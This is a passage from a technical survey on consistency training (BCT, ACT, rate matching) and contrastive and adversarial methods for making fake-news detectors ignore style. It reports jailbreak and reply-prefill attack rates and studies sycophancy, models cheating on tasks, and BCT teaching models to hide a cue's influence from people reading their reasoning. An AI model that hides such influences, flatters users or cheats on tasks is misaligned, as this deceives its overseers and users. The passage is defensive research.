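Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) is the output-level method. The model first answers the clean prompt with its original weights. Training then makes that same reply, $y$, more likely after the wrapped prompt:

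$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})$$

BCT uses ordinary cross-entropy, with the model's own reply as the label instead of a human one. Averaged over many sampled replies, this loss has the same gradient as the KL divergence from the original model's distribution of replies. BCT is therefore close to SheepDog's alignment loss, but with a frozen target, as in UDA.

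Activation consistency training (ACT) doesn't use replies at all. It compares the vectors that the model computes while reading the two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell,\,t}\ \big\| h_{\ell,t}(x';\theta) - h_{\ell,t}(x;\theta_0) \big\|^2$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. The original weights $\theta_0$ stay fixed. Irpan and colleagues gave this loss a weight of 0.0001, because small gradients on the activations can change a model's behaviour a lot.

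The average covers every layer but only the tokens that both prompts end with, because the cue's tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt and training on all positions proved unstable. In these models, a token's vector depends on everything before it. If the cue comes first, it therefore affects every token of the question, and ACT can correct all of them. If the cue comes last, the shared ending may contain little except the markers that close the prompt. ACT should be weaker in that case, although Irpan and colleagues found that it still helped.

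This restriction matters for news because two versions of a story can end differently. The gossip version of the Millbrook item ends with "BANNED it!" and the newspaper version with "following their injections". A defender could therefore apply ACT to a zero-shot detector only at the tokens after the article, such as the question "real or fake?". A RoBERTa classifier avoids the problem by using one vector for the whole text, so a defender can compare the two versions without matching up tokens.

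### What perfect agreement would achieve

Before training any models, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They used activation patching, which records a model's activations on one prompt and copies them into the model while it processes another. Copying activations from the clean prompt while the model processes the wrapped prompt imitates a model whose ACT loss is zero.

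On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, 86% of the patched answers resisted the user's wrong suggestion, compared with 49% without patching and 65% with a single layer patched. The other 14% of patched answers include plain mistakes and cases in which the model may have picked up the cue again once its reply began, because patching stops at that point.

ACT reached 64% on the same model, so training produced only about two fifths of the gain from patching. Training may have fallen short partly because it covered fewer tokens, but this is uncertain because Irpan and colleagues say in one place that the patching covered all prompt tokens and in another that it covered only the shared ending.

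### A near tie on sycophancy

The main comparison used four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a separate search for the best learning rate for each method. The table shows how often each model resisted a wrong suggestion:

| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
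| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

ACT did better on three models and BCT on two, with an average difference of less than half a point. BCT was slightly safer for general ability, changing accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion by −1.2 to +1.8 points, compared with −2.5 to +1.9 for ACT.

### A clear gap on harmful requests

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only training prompts that the model refused when clean and answered when wrapped, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They tested on two collections of wrapped harmful requests and on two sets of harmless requests that look harmful. These are the average rates of successful attacks, with the share of harmless requests answered in brackets:

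| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8% (82.5%) | 19.4% (81.6%) | 9.5% (79.8%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9% (83.9%) | 19.1% (85.4%) | 10.5% (81.3%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% (93.8%) | 57.8% (94.8%) | 27.0% (89.2%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0% (95.1%) | 47.5% (97.1%) | 14.7% (91.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% (93.8%) | 38.1% (88.3%) | 5.7% (75.5%) |

BCT stops more attacks on every model, but it also makes every model refuse more harmless requests. The increase is large on Gemini, at 18 points. Training Gemini with both losses gave 6.6% and 75.7%, nearly the same as BCT alone.

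On Gemma 3 27B, BCT cut successful attacks by 51 points and lost only four points on harmless requests, which suggests that it doesn't merely make models refuse more of everything. On Gemini, some other BCT settings lost less helpfulness but also gained less safety, while ACT didn't reduce attacks much at any setting. The loss in ordinary use should be smaller, since the harmless requests were few (191) and chosen to look dangerous.

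Some over-refusal is to be expected because every target reply in the training data is a refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the data would reduce the problem.

They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on refusals written by an older model, which resembles labelled augmentation. The fine-tuned Gemini model let through about 13% of attacks and answered 85% of harmless requests. This is arguably better than BCT's result, depending on how much one values helpfulness. As with SheepDog, much of the benefit may come simply from training on wrapped prompts.

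### Why the losses don't reduce each other

Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to resist sycophancy with BCT and with ACT, and tracked both losses in each run. BCT increased the distance between the activations for clean and wrapped prompts, which ACT minimises, while ACT barely lowered the cross-entropy that BCT minimises. Yet both methods made the model about equally resistant to wrong suggestions.

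BCT doesn't constrain how the model represents the user's suggestion while processing the prompt, because equal outputs don't require equal vectors. The model might even represent the suggestion more distinctly, since one way to disregard an opinion is to detect and discount it. Irpan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The other half of the finding may partly result from averaging. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens, and only the letter of the chosen answer depends on the cue. If ACT raises the probability of the correct letter from 10% to 90%, the loss on that token falls from 2.30 to 0.11. Averaged over the reply, the loss falls by only 0.02, which would hardly show on a graph even though the verdict has changed. A classifier's output loss isn't averaged with the loss on unaffected tokens, because the verdict is its only output.

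In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found the same split with a different method. They measured the average shift each kind of training causes in the activations of Gemma 3 4B. ACT and two other representation losses caused shifts in similar directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79 in a middle layer. BCT's shift was unrelated to the others in that layer and partly opposed to them in a deeper one.

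### How much depends on the choice of loss

The jailbreak results are evidence against only one representation loss, a squared distance computed on part of the prompt and given a tiny weight. Other representation losses might do better. The combined run is no better a test, because Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT's gradients overwhelmed ACT's.

Gautam and colleagues tried two alternatives. One matches the hidden values inside the model's feed-forward blocks by cosine distance. The other matches attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. They trained five open models with each method and measured how much more often a model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it. The first two columns of results give the share of this influence that remained after training. The last is the rate of sycophantic answers on a separate test, where 0.50 would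 mean no sycophancy:

| Training | Held-out cues | MMLU questions | Separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| BCT | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| ACT | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Feed-forward values | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Attention weights | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.84 |

Here the representation losses do much better than BCT on the first two measures, but BCT's results are suspiciously poor. On Gemma 3 4B it left the cue's influence on MMLU questions almost unchanged (0.520 before and 0.524 after), although Irpan and colleagues had used BCT to raise the same model's resistance by 12 points. A poor learning rate or too little training could explain this. The advantage of the representation losses is also limited, since every method left the models highly sycophantic on the separate test.

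The choice of distance made a large difference too. With the feed-forward loss on Gemma 3 4B, training reduced the influence from 0.532 to 0.070 with cosine distance and to 0.164 with squared error. With squared error on vectors scaled to length one, it fell only to 0.358. Gautam and colleagues blame the loss of information about the vectors' lengths, but cosine distance ignores length as well. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ of length one,

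$$\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\,(a \cdot b),$$

which is exactly twice the cosine distance. If they scaled each token's vector in this way, the two losses have the same minimum and can differ only in size. Averaging the squared error over thousands of coordinates would make it thousands of times smaller, and that probably left too weak a training signal. A representation loss can thus look useless simply because its weight is wrong.

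The two studies also disagree on harmful requests. In Gautam and colleagues' tests, BCT did not lower the attack success rate, which was 0.35 before training and 0.36 after it on one collection. Matching attention weights lowered the rate to 0.27 on average, but raised it from 0.06 to 0.27 on Qwen3-4B, which had refused nearly every harmful request before training.

BCT has a firmer advantage when the cue comes after the shared text. Some attacks insert words at the start of the model's reply. In these models, a token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so the prompt's activations are identical with and without the inserted words. A loss on those activations is therefore zero from the start and can't train the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, such insertions raised the rate of compliance by 52 percentage points before training, 50 after ACT, 46 after matching attention, and 0 after BCT. A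 RoBERTa detector wouldn't have this problem, because its tokens' activations depend on the text in both directions.

Representation losses also do poorly in long conversations. When a user rejected every answer for 20 turns, Gemma 3 27B gave highly distressed replies to 62% of everyday prompts by the last turn. BCT cut this to zero, while the three representation losses raised it to between 85 and 90%. Most of the conversation has no counterpart in the clean prompt, so Gautam and colleagues think many sets of activations satisfy the loss without making the model calm. Alternating the methods or applying them one after another didn't help.

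### Consistent answers that hide the cue

BCT trains the model to reproduce an entire reply to the clean prompt. That reply never mentions the user's suggestion, because the clean prompt doesn't contain one. Training on it therefore penalises the model for mentioning the suggestion, whether or not the suggestion affects the answer. The model could learn to stop mentioning a suggestion that still influences it, and anyone reading its reasoning to find such influences would miss this one.

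Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, propose to match only how often the model follows the cue. They sample many replies to each prompt and mark each reply $i$ with $T_i = 1$ if it gives the suggested answer and $T_i = 0$ if not. If $p'$ is the share of such replies to the wrapped prompt and $p$ the share for the clean one, each reply to the wrapped prompt earns the reward

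$$r_i = -(p' - p)(T_i - p').$$

Suppose the model gives the suggested answer in 40% of its replies to the wrapped prompt and 5% of its replies to the clean prompt. A reply that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets 0.35 × 0.4 = +0.14, regardless of what either says about the cue. Reinforcement learning then makes replies that don't follow the cue more common, until the two rates are equal and the reward is zero.

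Imran and colleagues compared rate matching with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. They trained on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested on that and five others. BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue more than rate matching did. On the other five cues, the methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching helped GPT-OSS on average.

Among questions where the cue had changed the answer, BCT substantially lowered the share of replies that mentioned the cue, in both models and for both trained and unfamiliar cues. Training on clean replies to clean prompts did not, so the consistency target must be responsible for the drop. Rate matching largely preserved the mentions, except for the trained cue in GPT-OSS.

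These counts come from different questions before and after training, so the share of mentions could fall without any reply becoming less candid. This would happen if BCT mostly stopped the cue from influencing answers in cases where the model had discussed it openly. That seems unlikely for GPT-OSS, because mentions of unfamiliar cues fell even though BCT didn't reliably reduce their average influence.

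Rate matching needs fewer questions, 64 compared with 2,048, but it used 128 sampled replies to each of the two versions of every question, or 16,384 replies in total. Imran and colleagues argue that ACT should also encourage concealment, because it too removes traces of the cue, but they didn't test this.

An ordinary news classifier can conceal little in this way. SheepDog's alignment loss already applies only to the verdict, as rate matching does. The problem would arise if an LLM detector that explains its verdicts were trained to give the same explanation for an article and its rewrite.

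### When the original answer is wrong

BCT and ACT both take the model's behaviour on the clean prompt as their target. Irpan and colleagues made sure that this behaviour was good in their jailbreak experiments by discarding the prompts on which it wasn't. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, examined what happens without such a safeguard. They deliberately gave open models one of four faults and then applied consistency training. The table shows the average change in the rate of faulty behaviour, in percentage points, over 20 runs for each entry:

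| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating to score well on a task | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Harmful behaviour spreading from narrow training | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on an irrelevant word in reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Both methods made sycophancy worse on average. It fell in only two of the 20 runs with ACT and seven of the 20 with BCT, although the result for BCT could be due to chance. Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to their models already being systematically sycophantic. Even the replies to clean prompts were often sycophantic, so training spread the fault to the wrapped prompts. They suggest that consistency training removes faults that appear only with some prompts and strengthens those that are stable.

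Unlike SheepDog, BCT and ACT don't train on correct labels for the originals, so their losses don't correct such errors. The same would be true of a news detector that learned consistency from unlabelled articles.

However, the size of these effects is hard to trust, since the models may have stopped cheating because they could no longer do the task. After ACT and BCT, they averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25%. After the other consistency methods in the study, they averaged about 52%.

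### Evidence from classifiers

Of these experiments, the review task is closest to text classification. Africa and Mani trained models to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews mentioning "ambiance" were always positive and all others were negative. The test data reversed this pattern. BCT reduced the models' reliance on the word in 14 of 20 runs and ACT in six of 20. Neither count alone differs reliably from chance. Together they weakly favour BCT, but the models still answered by generating text, and the damage to their general ability makes even this hint doubtful.

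The image tests described earlier provide a cleaner comparison because they varied only the penalty. Penalties on the logits did better than penalties on either the layer before or the softmax probabilities. This favours applying the penalty at the output level, but not with every output loss.

None of the news-detection studies discussed so far compares the two approaches directly on text. Doing so would only require training the same RoBERTa encoder on SheepDog's articles and rewrites, using either SheepDog's KL divergence or a distance between the vectors for an article and its rewrite. Each loss would need its weight tuned separately, because the experiments on language models show that a badly scaled loss can easily decide the result.

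## When does contrastive or adversarial training leave style in, or throw content out?

Tuning the weight of a loss doesn't help if the encoder learns the wrong features from the training texts. Contrastive learning removes what differs between paired texts and keeps what distinguishes one article from another. This separates style from content if the texts are paired correctly, and a theorem specifies which pairs work.

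### The conditions for recovering content

The theorem comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They write each observation as $x = f(c, s)$, where $c$ is a list of numbers describing the content and $s$ a list describing the style. Its partner in a positive pair is $\tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$. The main conditions are:

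- Both members of a pair have exactly the same content.
- Every style number changes in some pairs, and can move at least a little in any direction.
- The function $f$ is smooth and reversible, and any content can occur with any style.

An encoder $h$ with exactly as many outputs as there are content numbers then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x) - h(\tilde{x})\|^2 - H\big(h(x)\big),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how evenly the vectors fill the available space. The distance can reach zero only if the encoder ignores every style number that ever changes. The entropy is highest when the vectors fill the space evenly, and with no room to spare, that forces the encoder to keep different contents apart. At the minimum, the vector therefore contains all of the content, and no style beyond what the content itself predicts. InfoNCE approaches this objective as the number of negatives grows.

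In this theorem, "content" means whatever stays the same within every pair, which need not be what determines the correct label. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained encoders on computer-generated images of seven kinds of object. When the two images in a pair were small crops of the same picture, a classifier could identify the object from the encoder's vector only 14% of the time, no better than guessing. The encoder kept the background colour and almost nothing else, because that was enough to match the crops. Distorting the colours as well removed this cue, and accuracy rose to 100%.

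The size of the vector also matters. When it had more dimensions than there were content variables, the encoder used the extra ones to encode style, because this increases entropy. Nobody knows how many variables it takes to describe the content of a news article, so a defender can't choose the right size in advance. The theorem also assumes continuous content and unlimited data, and neither assumption holds for text.

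### Pairs with altered content

LLM rewrites don't always meet the first condition. In the human checks mentioned earlier, 58 of 60 rewrites in *MANTIS* kept their claims, but only seven of Tahmasebi and colleagues' ten negative rewrites did. The *MANTIS* annotators agreed on 95% of the pairs before they discussed the rest, but with only 60 rewrites, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 11%.

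The theorem, taken literally, implies that any fact the rewriter sometimes changes counts as style and that the best encoder drops it. But real encoders have spare dimensions and can benefit from a feature that usually matches between a story and its rewrite. Suppose a batch contains two versions of the Millbrook story that differ only in whether the hospital stopped giving the vaccine. If rewrites always preserve this fact, recording it gives the encoder one bit about which rewrite belongs to which story. If the rewriter reverses the fact at random in one pair out of 30, the encoder still gains 0.79 bits, so a few random errors do little harm.

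But rewriters' errors are systematic. The "allegedly" that GPT-3.5 added to the story about Malia Obama is a typical change for an objective tone. Suppose a tenth of the articles in a collection contain an accusation, half of them stating it as fact and half as an allegation. If the rewriter adds "allegedly" to two thirds of the flat statements, one pair in 30 is again wrong, but knowing whether the original hedged its accusation now gives only 0.19 bits about whether the rewrite does. Training therefore does little to make the encoder keep the difference between "he stole it" and "he allegedly stole it", which can determine whether a story is true. Human checks would be more useful if they counted errors by type, because the overall survival rate doesn't show this kind of error.

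### Style that never varies

The second condition fails whenever the two texts in a pair share some aspect of style. If a rewrite keeps the original's tone, for example, training rewards the encoder for representing tone. In *MANTIS*, three of the 60 rewrites didn't have the tone or framing the prompt asked for, and 56 both kept the claims and changed the presentation as intended.

Features that no prompt mentions are probably a bigger problem. A rewritten gossip item may keep its length, its order of events and its use of quotes from unnamed friends. The encoder will tend to keep these features because they are the same within a pair and differ between articles, which helps it match the two versions. If they also differ between real and fake news, a classifier can use them as it used tone.

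The rewriter's style is also constant, since SheepDog, AdStyle, MAGIC³ and MANTIS each take all their training rewrites from a single LLM. If both members of every pair are GPT rewrites, every text in the batch has GPT's style. That style doesn't help to match or separate texts, so the loss doesn't push the encoder either to represent it or to ignore it. If each pair contains a human original and a GPT rewrite, the encoder learns to ignore the differences between human and GPT style. Neither design trains it to handle prose from a different LLM. Pu and colleagues' detector did much worse on text from unfamiliar models, which suggests that LLMs differ enough for this to matter. Using several rewriters would be an obvious remedy.

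### Matching articles by topic

Even with perfect pairs, the encoder may learn only the easiest way to match them. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, analysed data with several independent features, each of which could fill the space of vectors evenly by itself. They proved that an encoder can minimise the InfoNCE loss whether it keeps or discards a given feature. This doesn't contradict von Kügelgen and colleagues, whose encoder has room for all the content. When there isn't enough room, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the encoder keeps an article's topic or its claims.

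In practice, encoders tend to learn easier features at the expense of harder ones. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower contrastive loss represented colour better but shape and texture worse. A low loss on news pairs might likewise mean only that the encoder recognises topics well.

Harder negatives change which features the encoder learns. With a lower temperature, or with negatives more similar to the original, the image encoders represented shape and texture better and colour worse. Robinson and colleagues also proved that if a feature is the same in an item, its positive and all its negatives, the best encoder discards it. If all the negatives for the Millbrook item were also about flu vaccines at Millbrook Hospital, the encoder would have to learn the claims but could lose the topic.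 A detector needs both, because whether "the hospital has stopped giving it" is true depends on which hospital is meant.

The proposed remedy, implicit feature modification, makes the task harder without choosing new negatives. It shifts the positive's vector away from the article's and the negatives' vectors towards it, by a distance $\varepsilon$. With vectors of length one, this subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the positive's similarity and adds $\varepsilon$ to each negative's. In the earlier example with a temperature of 0.1, the Millbrook item's similarities to its own rewrite, the divorce story and the interest-rate report were 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, giving a loss of 0.32. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they become 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3 and the loss rises to 1.33, so the encoder has to find further differences between the Millbrook item and the divorce story. Training averages the ordinary and modified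 losses. On ordinary and medical images, encoders trained this way discarded fewer features and did better on later tasks.

The quality of the rewrites also affects which features the encoder keeps. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied the solution with the smallest weights for linear encoders, since gradient descent tends towards simple solutions. This solution discards features relevant to the class if the augmentation preserves irrelevant ones better, even when the vector has enough dimensions for both. LLM rewrites probably preserve names and places better than hedges and attributions. If so, a contrastive encoder will represent who a story is about better than how firmly its claims are worded.

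### Class collapse

Labels can steer the encoder towards features that matter for the verdict, but the supervised contrastive loss is lowest when each class collapses to a single point. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Perfectly Balanced* that a new classification head trained on such a representation can't reliably separate subclasses. In LUN, for example, satire, hoaxes and propaganda would all merge into "fake". As with pair matching, a new classification head can't repair a detector that has learned the wrong rule, and a defender can't tell from the vectors which kinds of fake news the detector misses.

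Collapse can also make a style defence look better than it is. If the model maps every false story in the training set to one point, the sober and lurid versions of each story also map to that point. The distance between them is zero and a test for leftover style finds none, but the representation has also lost most of the content.

Adding a loss that pushes texts of the same class apart prevents collapse, but doesn't by itself restore useful detail. Chen and colleagues point out that the loss stays the same if two texts of one class swap vectors, so related texts need not end up near each other. They therefore also trained an autoencoder to reconstruct each text from its vector. Together, the two additions improved subclass classification by an average of 11.1 points across five datasets.

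How much of the ordinary contrastive loss does it take to prevent collapse? Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, found the exact condition. They gave the self-supervised loss a weight of $\alpha$ and the supervised loss a weight of $1 - \alpha$. With $m$ classes, $n$ items per class and temperature $\tau$, the best solution avoids collapse exactly when

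$$\alpha > \frac{mn - 1 + E}{n\,(m - 1 + E)}, \qquad E = \exp\!\left(\frac{m}{(m-1)\,\tau}\right).$$

For a batch of 16 real and 16 fake articles, $\alpha$ must exceed about 0.06 at a temperature of 0.1, and 0.29 at a temperature of 1. A small self-supervised term is therefore enough at the usual low temperatures. The formula assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions to reach the best arrangement, but the measured spread of real image representations followed it closely.

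Collapse may do little harm in practice. Lee and colleagues trained an image encoder on 100 classes and tested it on 11 other classification tasks. Average accuracy was 68.0% with the supervised loss alone, 69.1% with equal weights, and 63.1% without labels. The supervised-only encoder, which had nearly collapsed, was therefore about a point below the best one and about five points above the label-free encoder, which had spread its vectors most.

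Xue and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They proved that an encoder can collapse the classes on its training data and still separate subclasses in new data, although the solution with the smallest weights can't. In their simulation, training first separated the subclasses and later merged them. Stopping early might therefore preserve some of the differences between subclasses.

### What adversarial training leaves behind

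Adversarial removal doesn't need pairs, so it avoids the problem of altered content. But the adversary's failure is weak evidence that the removal worked, as *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed with small recurrent networks, which BERT and its relatives have since replaced. The networks predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether it had mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the representation. The race labels came from a model that used the author's location and choice of words.

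After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier on its vectors. In the experiment with sentiment and race, the adversary had an accuracy of 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%. The fresh classifier reached 56.0% with the same architecture and the same data. These are the fresh classifier's results in all four experiments:

| Main task and attribute | Encoder trained without an adversary | Encoder trained with an adversary |
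|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary scored about 50% in every case. Adversarial training roughly halved the fresh classifier's margin over guessing for race, but hardly reduced it for gender and age. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the fresh classifier did even better, scoring 59.7% for sentiment and race.

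The gap likely arises because the adversary learns from an encoder that keeps changing, while the fresh classifier learns from the finished one. Using five adversaries reduced the fresh classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the network couldn't learn the main task. Rare words seem to be part of the problem, since the tweets from which fresh classifiers consistently identified the author's race correctly contained rarer words, on which the encoder had received little adversarial training. Similarly, an encoder might learn to hide common signs of tone, such as capital letters, but not unusual gossip slang.

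*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) later found the same weakness in models that predict age. A logistic regression recovered much of the information that adversarial training was meant to suppress. The regression's accuracy fell, however, so the training had removed part of that information.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, explain how an adversary can fail to detect an unwanted feature that the main classifier still uses. Suppose that truth is 1 for a fake article and −1 for a real one, that tone is 1 for a lurid article and −1 otherwise, and that the encoder outputs truth plus 0.3 times tone. The four kinds of article then score 1.3, 0.7, −0.7 and −1.3. An adversary that must put its cut-off at zero classifies tone correctly for two of the four kinds, but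 one that can put it at 1 does so for three. If tone agrees with the label in the articles that are hardest to classify, including tone in the output widens the gap between real and fake, so training will favour an encoder that includes it.

Kumar and colleagues also show that removing a feature can damage a classifier that never used it. A classifier that predicts tone will usually rely partly on truth if the two are correlated, so deleting the direction it uses deletes some information about truth. The method that erases the difference between the average lurid and the average sober vector has the same flaw. Take vectors of the form (truth, tone), and suppose that 90% of lurid articles are fake and 90% of sober ones are real. The averages are (0.8, 1) and (−0.8, −1), so the erased direction is a mixture of both features. A head that uses only the first coordinate then gives these scores:

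| Article | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Fake, lurid | 1 | 0.12 |
| Fake, sober | 1 | 1.10 |
| Real, lurid | −1 | −1.10 |
| Real, sober | −1 | −0.12 |

Tone had no effect on the score before erasure, but afterwards a fake story scores nine times as high in a sober tone as in a lurid one. The linear guarantee still holds, because the lurid and sober texts now have the same average vector. The defender can avoid this by computing the direction from articles rewritten in both tones, so that truth cancels out when one version is subtracted from the other.

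Repeating the removal can make things worse. One common method trains a new tone classifier after each deletion and deletes its direction too. Kumar and colleagues proved that this can eventually erase the whole representation. In their experiments, it reduced the main classifier to guessing when the correlation was strong.

### Encoded but not used

A classifier that recovers information from a representation in this way is called a probe. A probe can find tone in a detector's vectors even if the detector doesn't use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. Yet for one type of model, a probe identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the model was trained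 on mixed tenses.

Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for that type of model fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. BERT and RoBERTa retain much more information from pretraining, so a probe would very likely find information about tone in them.

A probe may also pick up something that correlates with its target. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), probes trained to detect whether statements are true did badly on negated statements, so they had probably found a correlate of truth. Even a perfect content vector can appear to contain style. For example, if stories about miracle cures are usually lurid, a probe can predict their tone from the topic. In one of von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulations, the learned vector explained almost all the variation in content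 but also 80% of the variation in style, because the content influenced the style. The figure for style fell to 37% without that influence, and to at most 7% when all the content and style variables were independent of one another.

One check is to train the probe on a control task as well, in which each word is assigned a random label. A probe that does nearly as well on this task is probably memorising words. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes this method and another, called amnesic probing, which deletes a property from the representation and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Experiments with amnesic probing found no correlation between how well a probe recovers a property and how important the property is for the task. But Kumar and colleagues' criticism applies to amnesic probing, because the deletion may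 also remove features that the model does use.

Changing an article's tone and checking whether the verdict changes is a more direct test of a news detector than probing. Probes are more useful for estimating the risk that a new head, or further training, will start to use the style left in the representation.

### Evidence that style and content are entangled

Balanced data can make an encoder drop information without any penalty on the representation. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, studied the mirror image of the fake-news problem, in which style is the label and content is the misleading cue. They trained RoBERTa to recognise which of two English Bible translations a passage came from. In one extreme case, the translations covered entirely different passages, so the model could identify them by subject. In the other, they covered the same passages. The table shows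 accuracy when the test passages differed between the translations and when they were the same:

| Passages shared in training | Test with different passages | Test with the same passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 40% | 84.2% | 75.5% |
| 80% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| All | 87.4% | 86.7% |

Without shared passages, the model learned mostly subject matter and did little better than guessing once that cue was gone. Sharing 80% of the passages worked as well as sharing all of them. If this carries over to news, a defender may not need to rewrite every article in every tone.

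Liu and colleagues also trained a probe to match the vectors of the same passage in two translations. It succeeded more than 70% of the time when the model was trained on no shared passages, and less than 10% when it was trained only on shared ones. Ordinary cross-entropy training therefore removed most of the content that a linear probe could detect, because content no longer predicted the label. In a detector trained on balanced rewrites, the same process could remove tone, along with any facts that don't help predict the training labels. The removal was gradual, so a short training run may leave much of the cue in place.

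Style is harder to separate from truth if a model represents both along the same directions. In *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that pushing an LLM's activations towards Shakespearean English also made it give more false answers. They computed two directions for each attention head (a component that gathers information from other tokens): the average change in activation from ordinary to stylised answers, and from false to true ones. The style direction in one head was nearly at right angles to the truth direction in another. Within a single head, the two directions overlapped more if the head was sensitive to both style and truth.

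The evidence for this overlap is moderate. Shen and colleagues report a t-statistic of 2.71 with a p-value of 0.0011, but that t-statistic corresponds to a p-value of at least about 0.007. They also studied the truth of a model's own answers, which may involve different directions from judging someone else's article.

They found the style directions first and removed them from the truth directions, so that the model could adjust each without affecting the other. This assigns everything the two have in common to style. A detector that erased those style directions would lose the shared part of its evidence about truth, so a defender would instead have to protect the truth directions first and erase only the style that remains outside them.

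## What is lost when style carries information about the label?

Even an encoder that represents style and truth along separate directions can lose accuracy when it drops style. If most tabloid-style articles in a collection are fake, tone is evidence about the label, and a defence that removes tone removes that evidence. How much accuracy is lost depends on the type of invariance the defence enforces, because the term is used for two quite different requirements.

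Pairwise invariance requires a text and its rewrite to have the same representation, $h(x) = h(x')$. Pair matching encourages this directly, and SheepDog's consistency loss encourages the same agreement at the output. Marginal independence requires the vectors of the tabloid-style articles, taken together, to have the same distribution as those of the broadsheet-style articles. Gradient reversal encourages marginal independence when its adversary is trained on articles without rewrites.

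Neither condition implies the other. Suppose that 80% of the tabloid-style articles and 20% of the broadsheet-style ones are fake. A perfect detector judges every article by its claims, so restyling never changes its verdict. But it flags 80% of the tabloid-style articles and 20% of the broadsheet-style ones, so its verdicts aren't independent of style. A useless detector that labels every broadsheet-style article correctly and every tabloid-style article wrongly flags 20% of each group. Its verdicts are independent of style, but changing any article from one style to the other reverses the verdict.

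### The cost of independence

If the vectors are independent of style, so is any verdict that a head computes from them. The detector must then flag the same share $q$ of both groups. Since 80% of the tabloid-style articles are fake, at least $|0.8 - q|$ of the verdicts on them must be wrong, however well the detector chooses which ones to flag. For the broadsheet-style articles, the minimum is $|q - 0.2|$. The two error rates therefore satisfy

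$$e_{\text{tabloid}} + e_{\text{broadsheet}} \;\ge\; |0.8 - q| + |q - 0.2| \;\ge\; 0.6.$$

With groups of equal size, the average error is at least 30%. These are the lowest possible error rates for three values of $q$:

| Share flagged in each group | Tabloid-style errors | Broadsheet-style errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 0% | 60% | 30% |

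On articles in their original style, a detector that flags every tabloid-style article gets only 20% wrong, so the best independent detector does worse than the shortcut the defence was meant to replace.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the general result in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. They were studying fairness between groups of people, such as men and women, but the same mathematics applies to styles. If a predictor's output is independent of the group, its error rates in the two groups sum to at least the difference between the groups' shares of positive labels, whatever encoder and head it uses.

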